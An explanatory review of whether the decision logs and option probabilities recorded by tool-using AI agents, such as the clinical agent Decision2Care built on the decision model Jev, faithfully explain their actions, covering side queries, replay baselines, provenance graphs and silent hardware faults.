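# Whether the recorded decisions and probabilities of a tool-using AI agent explain why it acted

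## What an agent records and what counts as explaining its decision

An AI agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, often a call to a tool such as a database or search engine, and sees the result before choosing again. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) coupled to a loop that observes, plans, calls tools and checks outcomes. Agents usually keep a log. Some recent ones keep a much fuller log, or decision record, which stores for every step the question the model received, the information it had, the probability of each option, the rule used to pick the action, and the result. A hospital or bank that must answer for an agent's actions would like to learn the reasons for them from this record. Whether the record can provide those reasons depends on where the probabilities come from and what counts as a reason.

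Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle complaints. A customer writes that a strap on an $80 backpack ripped after a week of normal use, and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order's date and price in a database, then fetches the returns policy, which covers faulty stitching for 30 days and excludes damage by the customer. It can now issue the refund, ask for a photograph, or pass the case to staff, and it issues the refund.

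Engineers build such agents in two main ways. In a text-writing agent, the model writes out its reasoning and its tool calls as text. It might write a sentence about stitching that fails within a week, then a line that orders the payment. A program finds that line and runs it. The transcript contains a stated reason, but usually no probability for the photograph or the member of staff. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) states that when a model generates its answer as text, its probability for that answer is usually unavailable or unreliable.

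A decision agent has two parts, a decision model and a controller. The decision model takes a situation and a question and returns a probability for each listed answer, without writing any text. The controller, ordinary program code, turns those probabilities into actions by fixed rules. In the shop, the controller might query the decision model on whether the policy covers the damage, get back 0.81, and apply a rule that the shop wrote in advance: pay if the probability is at least 0.5 and the price is under $100. The name "decision agent" comes from *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents Decision2Care, an agent that works up emergency patients this way. By default, a decision agent logs probabilities without reasons, the reverse of what a text-writing agent logs.

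### Decision models and their questions

Decision models are a very new product. The company TypeSafe AI announced the first, Jev, in mid-September 2026 and called it a "System One model", after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgment. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), described it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". Competitors followed within weeks. Le Fil IA (2026), in *20 alternatives à Jev*, counted at least twenty by the middle of October, including Clef, from the network company Cloudflare, and a Decisions API from OpenAI. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, reported another from Microsoft. Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, described a public leaderboard that had about 150 such models by November. Clef and several others are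 open, so researchers can examine their internals. Nobody outside TypeSafe can do this with Jev, because the company has not published its architecture, weights or training data.

*System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2026) defines a new type of model, the decision model, by its interface. The model takes a state *s*, a question *q* and a set of allowed answers *A*, and returns *p*(*Y* | *s*, *q*, *A*), a probability for each answer *Y* in the set. An ordinary classifier, such as a spam filter, returns only *p*(*Y* | *s*), because its developers fixed the question and the labels when they trained it. With a decision model, the developer can write a new question and new answers in plain words, and the same model handles them. Every probability in the record is therefore relative to a set of answers that some person or program chose, and an option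 missing from that set gets no probability, however sensible it would have been.

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists three types of question: a choice among options, a score on a scale, and a yes/no question, for which the company coined the word "noul". The backpack complaint comes from Rastogi and Saravia, who ask one question of each type about it. The choice is the review's main topic (customer service, delivery, price or product quality), the score is how positive the review is on a five-step scale, and the yes/no question is whether the reviewer asks for a refund.

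A choice returns a probability for each option, with the most probable one as the answer, and a yes/no question returns a single number between 0 and 1. A score returns a probability for each step of the scale and, according to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the probability-weighted mean of the steps. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on steps 0 to 3 give a mean of 1.4. Probabilities of 0.65 on step 0 and 0.35 on step 4 give the same mean but are a very different reading of a complaint. A log that kept only the mean would not distinguish the two.

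Jev's choices and scores also come with a "confidence" figure, which is easy to mistake for a probability. For a choice among *K* options whose top probability is *p*, *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives confidence as (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*). A top probability of 0.70 therefore becomes a confidence of 0.60 with four options and 0.40 with two.

### Where the probability of an option comes from

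The 0.81 in the shop's log could have any of four origins, and they do not all measure the same thing.

A decision model returns the probability directly, in one pass over the text, but designs differ in how they compute it. The open model Nimble labels the options A, B, C and so on, and compares how highly its underlying language model scores each letter as the next piece of text. Rastogi and Saravia's design measures how similar the model's internal representation of the question is to its representation of each option. They trained five such readout methods on the same small model and the same data, and all five scored between 81.3% and 82.0% accuracy on the kinds of text used in training. The choice of readout therefore seems to matter little for accuracy, though equally accurate readouts can still give different probabilities.

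A developer can also take an unmodified general-purpose language model, read the likelihoods it assigns to the answer letters, and rescale them to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to the letter A, 0.10 to B, and the remaining 0.60 to text that is neither. The log will show 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and will omit the 0.60. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), which tests decision models alongside general ones, acknowledges that the readout method may affect comparisons between them.

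One can also ask a text-writing model how sure it is. But a reply such as "85% confident" is just more generated text, and nothing ties it to the process that produced the answer. Roitman (2026) regards these stated percentages as notoriously unreliable in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's handbook.

The last method is to run the system many times on the same input and count its answers. If it answers yes in 70 runs out of 100, the estimate is 0.70. Roitman calculates how many runs this takes. The standard error after *N* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), so in the worst case, *p* = 0.5, it takes 97 runs to be within 0.10 of the true share with 95% confidence, and 9,604 runs to be within 0.01. The text-writing agent that Bao and colleagues used for comparison bases its confidence signal on five runs, which gives a standard error of about 0.22 in the same worst case.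 The share of runs that end in yes measures how consistently one particular system gives the same answer, including any effect of chance in its tool calls. A decision model's output is a separate estimate by a separate model and may not match that share, so Roitman seems too quick to present it as a shortcut to the same quantity in a single pass.

None of these methods guarantees calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out right. Rahimi and colleagues point out that making the numbers sum to 1 ensures only that they form a valid distribution.

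### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The standard statement of this distinction for language models is in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who credit the idea to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

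They argue that testing an explanation by whether it helps people also fails. A tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

The problem arises for agents as well. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to explain an agent's behavior from observed states and actions alone, without looking inside the model that chose the actions. The explanations were as helpful as a human expert's. They may often have been correct, but their helpfulness doesn't establish that. Such explanations can also be written from a decision record, which contains the same kind of material. People's explanations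 of their own choices are no more reliable. Roitman recounts early experiments by Wason and Evans in which subjects gave logical justifications for answers that superficial features of the task had prompted.

Two other points from Jacovi and Goldberg apply to decision records. They warn against trusting a system merely because its designers call it inherently interpretable, which is "a claim until proven otherwise" and has to pass the same tests as any other explanation. They also hold that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies, so the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that the test must be one the explanation could fail.

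### Three accounts of one refund

Suppose the shop's manager opens the record to find out why the agent paid. She finds the question about coverage, the answer 0.81, the rule and the payment. This gives her a rule-level account, which identifies the rule that turned a probability into the action. The controller paid because 0.81 is above 0.5 and $80 is below $100. She can check this by hand, and can work out that a probability of 0.49 or a price of $120 would have stopped the payment. In a text-writing agent, the corresponding account contains almost no explanation, because the only rule is that the program runs whatever command the model writes.

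She cannot tell from the record why the number was 0.81 rather than 0.30. She needs an evidence-level account, which identifies the information that would have changed the decision had it been different. The model was given the complaint, the order and the policy. Its decision may have depended on the ripped strap, or on the customer's request for a refund, which has no bearing on whether the policy covers the damage. The record contains both but doesn't show which one mattered. To find out, she would have to delete a sentence, ask the model again and see whether its answer changed.

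A computation-level account goes further and describes how the model's internal processing produced 0.81 from that text. Two models might both return 0.81 and respond the same way to every deletion the manager tries, yet compute the number differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume the opposite, that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. The manager needs access to the internal processing to get this kind of account, and Jev's users see only its inputs and outputs. With an open model, a researcher can study that processing, but has to do so separately because a log of questions and probabilities doesn't record it.

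So the record shows what the agent did and how probable each option was. Someone must still show that it also gives the reason.

There are good reasons to expect records to help. Bao and colleagues observe that a text-writing agent's rationale may omit the evidence it acted on, a concern based on studies of models' written reasoning. This is less likely with a controller, because its rules produce the action. If the log is complete, the rule-level account is faithful, and a reviewer can confirm it by rerunning the rules on the stored numbers. TypeSafe AI also advises developers to break a complex judgment into narrow questions and combine the answers in code, which lets people inspect more of the reasoning. A reviewer can also change a piece of evidence in a saved state and rerun each question in a fraction of a second. Records also expose steps that a good outcome would hide. *Right Diagnosis,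 Unsafe Route* (2026) sets out a method for auditing clinical AI that rates each decision on the evidence available at the time, because an acceptable final diagnosis can conceal unsafe decisions.

Recorded probabilities are doubtful as explanations because the record does not show how the agent arrived at them, which is what most needs explaining. For example, before any test, Bao and colleagues' agent put the probability of cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, at 0.89 in a patient whose gallbladder had already been removed. The record contains the 0.89 and the patient history behind it. Bao and colleagues attribute the error to a line in that history that gave cholecystitis as the reason for the operation, and they are very likely right. But this is their interpretation of the record, and it remains only plausible until someone changes that line, runs the agent again and sees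 the probability fall. *From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations of tool-using agents must cover how the results of tool calls causally influence what the system does, and it still lists faithful explanation among the field's open challenges. Recording precise probabilities does not meet that challenge, and it may make an untested explanation easier to believe.

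## An agent that records a probability for every option: Decision2Care

Bao and colleagues report that, for an average emergency patient, Decision2Care asks its decision model, normally Jev, 233 questions and logs the probability of every option in each one. With so many probabilities recorded, it is hard to tell which of them influenced what the agent did.

### From history to diagnosis

The agent works from a file on the patient, called the clinical state, which at the start contains the patient's sex and the history that the hospital recorded. The controller then asks the decision model which of the available actions should come next. Five of the actions are tools, which fetch the physical examination, vital signs, laboratory results, imaging reports or list of home medications. The sixth gives the final diagnosis. The controller runs the action with the highest probability, adds the result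 to the file and asks again.

Most tools then use yes/no questions to decide what to fetch. For a physical examination, the controller asks about each body system in turn and retrieves the findings for every system where the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5. For laboratory tests, a choice question first ranks the groups of tests. The controller goes down that ranking and asks whether to order each test now. It places the order from the first group in which any test has a "yes" probability of at least 0.5.

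Bao and colleagues summarize this as ordering a test once its probability reaches 0.5, but imaging follows a different rule. For imaging, the model picks the most probable option from the remaining scans and an option to stop imaging. It could therefore order a CT scan at 0.35 if every alternative scored lower, but not a blood test at 0.49. The log includes the rule that applied, partly because anyone auditing it needs to know.

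The study used old hospital records, so the agent "ordered" a scan by looking up an existing report. If the hospital had never done the scan, the tool returned a message saying the scan was unavailable. Reports existed for 72% of the CT scans that the agent requested, 63% of the ultrasounds and only 15% of the MRI scans, so the evidence the agent received depended partly on what the treating doctors had ordered.

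The loop ends when giving the final diagnosis becomes the most probable action, as it did in 97% of runs, or when the agent runs out of tools or reaches 30 actions. The controller then works down ICD-10-CM, the American catalogue of diagnosis codes, from chapter to block to category to individual code. At each of the upper levels, it keeps the four or five most probable branches. It scores each path by multiplying the probabilities along it, so branches at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of 0.648. The code with the best score usually becomes the diagnosis, but if a code from another category has a similar score, this triggers one more choice question.

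The log records each question with its options and their probabilities, the clinical state that the model read, the rule, the action, its result and the final code. Decision2Care also uses the same two kinds of question to select treatments and, in a separate set of patients, to estimate the risk of death, and it keeps the same kind of log.

### The patient with a pulmonary embolism

The patient without a gallbladder had come in with pain in the right upper abdomen shortly after the operation to remove it. The cause was a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung and one of the diagnoses doctors most often miss. Despite the missing gallbladder, the model gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89 from the history alone, and embolism 0.05. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after one of the chest, and the agent filed a code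 for pulmonary embolism. It reached the right diagnosis in all five runs of this case.

Plotted as a curve, these numbers look like an agent changing its diagnosis in response to evidence. They are also an unusually clear example. Bao and colleagues picked their examples from work-ups that began with a wrong disease at a probability of 0.50 or more and switched to the right one at a test that guidelines recommend. They ranked these by the size of the switch and by the length and variety of the work-up, then took the top case for each disease. This is a sensible way to find a clear illustration, but it cannot show how often the agent's records are this clear.

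### Numbers that steer the agent and numbers that do not

The 0.05, the 0.45 and the 0.96 come from a question that Bao and colleagues put to the model after the runs had finished. They rebuilt the file as it stood at each step and asked the model to choose among the study's 12 diseases and "other". The result is a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. A question put to a saved state only to record the answer is a side query. The probabilities of the actions steered the agent, and the controller never used the side query.

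The controller picked the chest scan before the 0.45 probability of embolism existed. The rise to 0.45 therefore cannot be why the agent ordered the scan, although it is natural to read the record that way. If nobody had asked about the 12 diseases, the agent would have fetched the same results in the same order and filed the same code. The model is fast enough to be asked during the work-up, but that would not change the agent's actions, because no rule in the controller uses the answer.

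The natural reading may still be essentially right. One model read the same file for both questions, and whatever in the file raised the probability of embolism may also have raised that of the chest scan. But the record would look the same if the model had ranked the chest scan highly for another reason, such as the abdomen having already been scanned. In the three work-ups that the paper describes in most detail, the code that the agent would have filed changed at the same step as the leading disease or one step later. So the curve is a fair guide to where the diagnosis was heading, but this doesn't establish that it caused the diagnosis.

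Jev can give different probabilities for the same label on the same text, depending on the form of the question. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked about the same label in different ways. The probabilities from a yes/no question and a choice question differed by 0.09 on average, while those from two identical requests differed by only about 0.01. The developer does not guarantee that such answers agree. *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch and finds that adding even neutral descriptions to the options shifts the probabilities. Since answers to two versions of one question can differ, Jev's answer to a question about diseases is an uncertain guide to what produced its answer about scans.

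Li and colleagues also found that sending Jev ten questions in one request changed its answers no more than repeating a request did. This suggests that a request can include a side query without affecting the answers to the main questions.

Each time Decision2Care's controller asks which action to take, it also runs a side query asking whether the findings are enough to name the diagnosis with high confidence. It logs this probability but doesn't use it. A reviewer who wanted to know why the agent stopped testing would probably look at this number first, and it would be the wrong one. Bao and colleagues come close to the same mistake when they write that the agent kept ordering tests "as it deemed the evidence insufficient". More accurately, the final diagnosis was not yet the most probable action.

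The differential does not determine the final diagnosis either. At the end of the work-up, it ranked the true disease first in 93.3% of runs, but the agent filed the correct code in only 86.5%. In at least 6.8% of runs, then, the agent filed a wrong code even though the differential ranked the true disease first. The differential and the final code have different sets of options. Of the 144 wrong codes that the agent gave to patients with cholecystitis, 103 were for gallstones without cholecystitis, which is not an option in the differential. A doctor who read only the differential could think that the agent had diagnosed such a patient correctly.

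The differential is therefore an odd centrepiece for an audit. Clinicians can read it at a glance because they think in lists of diseases, but it is a commentary added afterwards. The action probabilities determined the agent's choices, but they contain little medical information. For example, a high probability for "imaging" doesn't show what the scan was meant to find.

### How well the agent performs

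Bao and colleagues tested the agent on 546 emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 12 diseases. They excluded patients whose history revealed the diagnosis, and ran each case five times.

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIRA-v2, the agent used for comparison. It is a text-writing agent in which one language model plays a physician and another plays the patient. The physician model asks questions, calls tools for examinations and tests, and ends with a diagnosis and a written trace of its reasoning.

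Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of runs. MIRA-v2 scored 86.1%, 89.9% or 91.7%, depending on which of three language models it used. Giving up text made Decision2Care significantly less accurate than the two better versions of MIRA-v2, but not the third, and more than half of the gap with those two came from cholecystitis. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with 92 to 100 seconds for MIRA-v2, and one pass through all 546 admissions cost $1.31. This speed and low price also help with explanation, because a reviewer can change a piece of evidence and run the case again many times.

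Decision2Care had an advantage in this comparison because it received the recorded history directly, and in 164 admissions that history included some of what had happened in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to get its history from the simulated patient, whose instructions restricted such details. The advantage was probably small, because Decision2Care's disease-weighted accuracy on the cases shared with MIRA-v2's benchmark was 84.6% with or without those admissions.

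"Right" also means only that the code matched the diagnosis in the hospital's records. Zhang and colleagues report that physicians reviewed 181 of MIRA-v2's cases without knowing the source of each diagnosis. In 4.4% of those cases, the physicians judged the agent's diagnosis valid even though it disagreed with the record.

### Agreement with guidelines

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the agent reached its diagnoses by sensible means. To check, Bao and colleagues listed the tests on which medical guidelines base each diagnosis, such as chest CT, ultrasound of the veins or a D-dimer blood test for embolism, and lipase, amylase or abdominal imaging for pancreatitis. In 1,009 of the 2,730 runs, at least one step raised the probability of the true disease by 0.20 or more. The largest rise followed a guideline test in 760 of those runs (75.3%). If the largest rise had instead followed a random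 action from the same case, the figure would have been about 30%.

This is evidence that the differential responds to informative results. A model that settled on a disease for irrelevant reasons, then raised its probability whatever the results, would not produce this pattern. The effect is also large for the tests that should matter medically. Lipase and amylase results raised the probability of pancreatitis by 0.42 on average in patients who had it, while most other groups of blood tests changed the probability of the true disease by less than 0.07 in either direction.

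But guidelines recommend these tests because they separate one disease from another, so any system that reads charts accurately will tend to show its largest rise in probability after them, whatever its method. A program that relied entirely on the radiologist's summary, ignoring the history and blood tests, would also do well on this measure. The researchers masked the name of the disease in the reports, which stops a system from simply copying it, but a report can point clearly to a disease without naming it. The 30% baseline is also easy to beat, since a random action is often a physical examination, which raised the probability of the true disease by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.21 for a CT report.

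The result varies by disease, partly because of which tests are on the guideline list. All 45 marked rises in embolism cases followed a guideline test, but only 61% of those in cholecystitis cases did. The cholecystitis list omits CT, so a rise after an informative CT report counted as a miss. The 75.3% figure also excludes the 1,721 runs without a marked rise. Many of these had little room for one, because the history alone ranked the true disease first in 71.4% of all runs.

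Most importantly, the rises were measured in the side query. They show which results changed the model's answer to a question about diseases, but the final code depended on other questions. To connect the two, Bao and colleagues also ran a different and stronger kind of experiment, in which they removed results from finished files and had the model code the diagnosis again.

### Three decision models under one controller

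The controller can use models other than Jev. Bao and colleagues replaced Jev with PPLX decider, an open decision model from the company Perplexity, and then with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model whose likelihoods for the answer letters they converted into probabilities. They kept the tools, questions and rules the same. The results for individual diseases changed, though overall accuracy stayed nearly the same.

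| Disease (admissions) | Jev | PPLX decider | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 diseases (546) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| Cholecystitis (129) | 77.7% | 80.6% | 87.8% |
| Pancreatitis (52) | 91.5% | 85.8% | 82.7% |
| Urinary tract infection (18) | 82.2% | 61.1% | 52.2% |
| Pulmonary embolism (15) | 92.0% | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| Heart attack (13) | 69.2% | 90.8% | 84.6% |

The last three rows cover very few patients, so any single figure is weak evidence. Still, Qwen leads Jev by ten points in cholecystitis and trails in several smaller groups. These differences nearly cancel out, so the totals are similar even though the two diagnosed different patients correctly.

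Two models that give the same diagnosis may have relied on different evidence. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) call this decision-basis multiplicity in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in chance factors, such as their random starting values or the order of the training data. When networks of similar accuracy gave the same answer to the same input, the input features that appeared to matter often differed. They caution that their method shows which features are associated with a prediction, not the mechanism that produced it. Their networks were small classifiers of images and tables, very different from a clinical agent. But Jev, PPLX decider and Qwen differ in far more than their random starting values, so there is even less reason to assume that they work alike.

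The agent applies the 0.5 threshold to whatever numbers the model in use returns, and the researchers did not adjust one model's scale to match another's. Two models can therefore also order different tests for the same patient and reach the same code from different files. The guideline analysis covers only the runs with Jev, so it cannot show whether the same results influenced the other two models.

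The rules are the same under all three models, so someone reading a log can still rely on an explanation that consists of rules after the model is swapped. An explanation in terms of evidence applies to only one model, and the hospital would have to establish it again after every replacement. Being able to choose the model partly makes up for this. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) notes that Jev 1.13.0, the version used here, is closed. The two replacements ran on a single small computer belonging to the researchers, where their internals can be studied.

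### The claim that every step is auditable

Bao and colleagues claim that a clinician can audit each step of a work-up. They have in mind the morbidity and mortality conference, where hospital doctors review a missed diagnosis and ask what was known at each point and why someone did or did not order a test. Decision2Care can order only tests on its menu. For each test it considered but did not order, the log records the probability and the rule that excluded it. A reviewer can also remove a result and query the agent again, and the researchers traced each of the agent's four most confident errors to a single imaging report.

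One of Decision2Care's treatment examples supports the claim especially well. A patient with appendicitis had a recorded allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. The agent first selected metronidazole with ceftriaxone, but its allergy check flagged the ceftriaxone. On the second attempt, the check flagged cefazolin. The third combination, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, passed. A doctor who asks why this patient did not get ceftriaxone can find a true and useful answer in the log, because in this case the recorded probability triggered the rule that changed the order, with no side query involved.

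The claim is weaker for the diagnosis, where the log shows which rule led to each action, but the medical reasons come from the differential and from experiments on the saved files. It is more accurate to say that the record lets us test the evidence behind a diagnosis than that it contains that evidence.

Bao and colleagues state several limits. The study used old records, and only prospective trials can show how clinicians would use the log, what a review would cost and whether patients would benefit. They tested how well the agent's confidence ranks cases but have not yet checked its calibration. The agent can be confident and wrong, and it reads the radiologist's report without seeing the images. They also propose a more direct test than measuring agreement with guidelines. Researchers would write down in advance how a particular finding should change a decision, then give the agent that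 finding and see what it does. This test needs the file exactly as the model read it, which Decision2Care's analyses rebuild from the log.

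## Checking that the record is complete and can be replayed

Before a reviewer changes a finding and asks the agent to decide again, she needs to replay the record by feeding the stored inputs back in unchanged and checking whether the agent makes the same decision. If the same inputs can lead to different decisions, a different decision after a change is weak evidence that the change caused it. Replaying works only if the record contains all the inputs.

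### What a record must contain

| Part of the record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact question | Jev's probabilities shift with the form of a question, so a paraphrase tests something else |
| The options, in order | Probabilities are relative to the options on offer, and a model that labels them A, B and C gives an option a new letter when the order changes |
| Everything the model read, as text | A document number does not show what the document contained that day |
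| Each tool's inputs and outputs | The same database query may return something different later |
| The model's version and settings | Another version may give the same text a different probability |
| The rule and its thresholds | In Decision2Care, 0.49 rules out a blood test but may be enough for a scan |

A thorough log would also list the other questions sent in the same request, in case bundling them affected the answers. Decision2Care's log includes most of the items in this table.

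The manager of the online shop can replay the backpack refund in three ways. She can rerun the controller's rules on the stored 0.81. This is arithmetic, so any mismatch means the record is wrong or incomplete. She can send the stored text and question to the decision model again and check whether it still returns about 0.81. She can also let the agent handle the whole complaint again, including the database lookups, but then a small difference at one step can change every later step.

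She should expect an exact match only from the rules. For everything else, she must first measure the repeat baseline, which is how much the results vary between runs on identical input, before she can interpret any other difference. Li and colleagues measured a baseline of 0.01 for a single question with Jev, so if she deletes a sentence and 0.81 becomes 0.80, that is no evidence that the sentence mattered. But a difference of 0.01 matters near a threshold, because 0.497 and 0.503 lead to different actions. Decision2Care asks so many questions per patient that some answers will probably fall that close to 0.5, and one extra test changes the file used for all later questions. The baseline for a whole run can therefore be much larger than for one question.

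A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. Even at zero, where the model should always pick its most probable continuation, identical requests sometimes lead to different actions. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of runs that began with identical requests at temperature zero. The agent took different actions in 2 of 39 pairs with one small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, and in 3 of 18 pairs with another, Gemma 3 4B.

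### Time order and dependence

Most agents log their steps in time order. The shop's log shows that the agent looked up the price, fetched the policy, then paid, but not whether the payment depended on either. A provenance graph adds these dependencies. Its nodes are the steps and the pieces of information, and each link shows how one node relates to another.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and defined nine kinds of link. They deliberately left out time order because two adjacent steps may be unrelated. They also distinguished evidence that influenced a decision from evidence that supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

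Some links in such a graph are more reliable than others. The software that runs the agent can log directly that a step used or produced a document. A citation written by the model is only the model's declaration, which Wang and colleagues treat as the weakest kind of link. An evidence-level account needs a link showing that the decision would have been different without a certain result. No log contains such a link, however detailed it is, so the link has to be inferred from an experiment, such as a replay with that result removed.

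The links that software can log for a decision agent are accurate but not very informative. Decision2Care's controller sends the model the whole clinical state with each question, so a graph of these links would connect every decision to every earlier result.

Text-writing agents choose what to pass to each tool, which makes their graphs more selective. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that rebuilds the graph from an ordinary log. The prototype searches each tool call's inputs for identifiers, file names or web addresses that an earlier call returned, and adds a link for every exact match. Looser matches, such as shared search terms, are kept as candidate links, and a language model may propose corrections. Exact, candidate and model-proposed links can be told apart in the graph.

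In one example, an agent calculated a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph shows several physical constants feeding into one intermediate value, which feeds into two energy calculations. In the log, long tool responses separate these steps. The system is at an early stage. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 links by hand in 10 logs and call the results promising, but they give no figures. Even an exact match shows only that the agent passed a value along, and the final answer might have been the same without it.

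It is also unclear how much the extra links help in practice. USC Viterbi's *auditable*, an open-source tool built on a similar graph, comes with the caveat that its dependency links improve on predictions from the size of a run only for some combinations of learning method and tasks.

The same project uses "replay" differently from this section, to mean repeating a decision with current data. In its main example, an agent approves a payment of $2,083.20 because the budget covers it. Six days later the budget has fallen below that amount, and the tool repeats the decision with the new figure and reverses the payment. This tests whether the decision should still stand, which is useful to a finance department. To find out why the agent approved the payment, a reviewer has to replay the decision with the old budget.

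All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of tracing systems and found none that reported protection against tampering. This is a serious gap when the company under review also holds the log.

### When a tool silently returns wrong numbers

A record can be complete and still contain a wrong number. Some faulty graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, return incorrect but plausible values without raising an error. Yi and colleagues collected such values from real faulty chips and built BioAgent-DF, a method for testing how these values affect an agent.

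The method saves a tool's output twice, once from a healthy chip and once from a faulty one. The agent always runs on healthy hardware. It runs twice with the correct values to give the repeat baseline, and once with the corrupted values. In a restoration run, the researchers copy the correct values back over the corrupted ones and check that the original behavior returns.

The researchers tried this on agents that judge scientific claims. The agent receives a list of papers with relevance scores, reads up to six of them, and returns a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) with the sentences it cites. The researchers picked 27 combinations of a claim and a set of corrupted scores, choosing only those where the corruption had changed which papers made the top ten. They ran each combination in eight batches.

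With Gemma, the corrupted scores changed the papers read in 32 of 152 complete comparisons and the cited sentences in 35. With Qwen, the cited sentences changed in 25 of 208. The verdict never changed. The second correct run and the fully restored run never differed from the first correct run, so the corrupted scores almost certainly caused these changes in the evidence. But only seven combinations showed the same change in all eight batches, and they involved just two claims.

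One of the two claims is that reactive oxygen species activate a protein called FoxO3a when neurons die. With the correct scores, Gemma cited a sentence about reactive oxygen species and autophagy, in which cells break down their own parts. With the corrupted scores, it cited a sentence about how reactive oxygen species help to sense the size of microbes. It returned the correct label, "supported", both times, although neither sentence supports the claim. Checking only the label would have missed the change in citation, and it would have been wrong to take either citation as the reason for the label.

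Under an earlier prompt, the corrupted scores turned a wrong verdict into the correct one in six Gemma comparisons, while the papers read and the citations stayed the same. These changes did not recur after the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. Copying back all the scores always worked, but no smaller set that the researchers tried both restored the original citations and, in reverse, reproduced the altered ones. The experiment therefore shows that the scores mattered, but doesn't identify which score was responsible.

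In the same task, under the earlier prompt, the researchers removed the titles and abstracts from the search results but kept the document numbers and scores. Every run then ended in "not enough information", which differed from the full-text verdict in 57 of 81 comparisons with Qwen. A log that kept only document numbers and scores would contain the same search results in both conditions, and a replay from it would often produce the wrong verdict.

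### Why the baseline matters

The 27 combinations came from cases where the corruption had already changed the search results. Without that selection, corruption changed outcomes no more often than repeating the correct run did. In 382 comparisons with Qwen, corrupted scores changed the papers read in 3, the citations in 5 and the verdict in 2, while repeating the correct run changed them in 4, 8 and 2. Without the second correct run, the researchers could have reported the five citation changes as damage from the faulty chip.

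The corrupted run needs repeats as well, because corruption might make an agent less consistent instead of moving it to a new answer. Yi and colleagues therefore calculate

δ = *d*(CH) − ½ [*d*(HH) + *d*(CC)]

where *d*(CH) is the share of pairs that differ when one run used corrupted values and the other used correct ones. *d*(HH) and *d*(CC) are the same share among correct runs and among corrupted runs. For one claim, Qwen read different papers in one of its eight corrupted runs and in none of the correct ones. This gives *d*(CH) = 1/8 and *d*(HH) = 0. Among the 28 possible pairs of corrupted runs, 7 include the odd one out, so *d*(CC) = 1/4 and δ = 0. The change was no larger than the variation among the corrupted runs themselves.

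A reviewer who deletes a sentence from a patient's file can use the same formula, replacing the corrupted scores with the altered file.

### Going back to the state before the error

BioAgent-DF's drug-safety tasks show that a replay has to restore the predictions the agent received. An agent called Biomni, running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol, received predictions of whether each of 2,009 compounds would block hERG, a potassium channel in the heart. In one task, it picked the 402 highest-scoring compounds to measure. In the other, it decided which compounds needed a laboratory test and which could advance without one. The agent did each task three times with each of 16 corrupted sets of predictions. In 39 of these 96 runs, its decision differed from the one it made with the correct predictions.

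The agent applied its rule correctly every time. For example, compound K12252, a labeled blocker, had a correct probability of 0.313, just above the testing threshold of 0.305. The faulty chip returned 0.299, so the agent let the compound advance untested. A rule-level account of that decision would be faithful even though the decision was wrong. The usual summary figures also looked normal, since the list of 402 always contained 351 labeled blockers.

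In an earlier series of 16 corrupted outputs, testing that each probability was a valid number between 0 and 1 flagged none, while checksums, which verify the arithmetic by adding up rows and columns, flagged all 16. On one healthy chip, a fast version of the checksums lengthened the calculation from 0.47 to 0.59 seconds. An auditor can't run checksums on a log that has only the final probabilities, so they have to be run when the tool runs.

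The researchers then tried to repair the 39 decisions after the agent had read the faulty predictions, written its report and prepared its action. Replacing the prediction file with a correct one recovered none of them. The researchers recovered all 39 by restoring the state saved before the agent read the file and continuing with scores recomputed and certified on trusted hardware.

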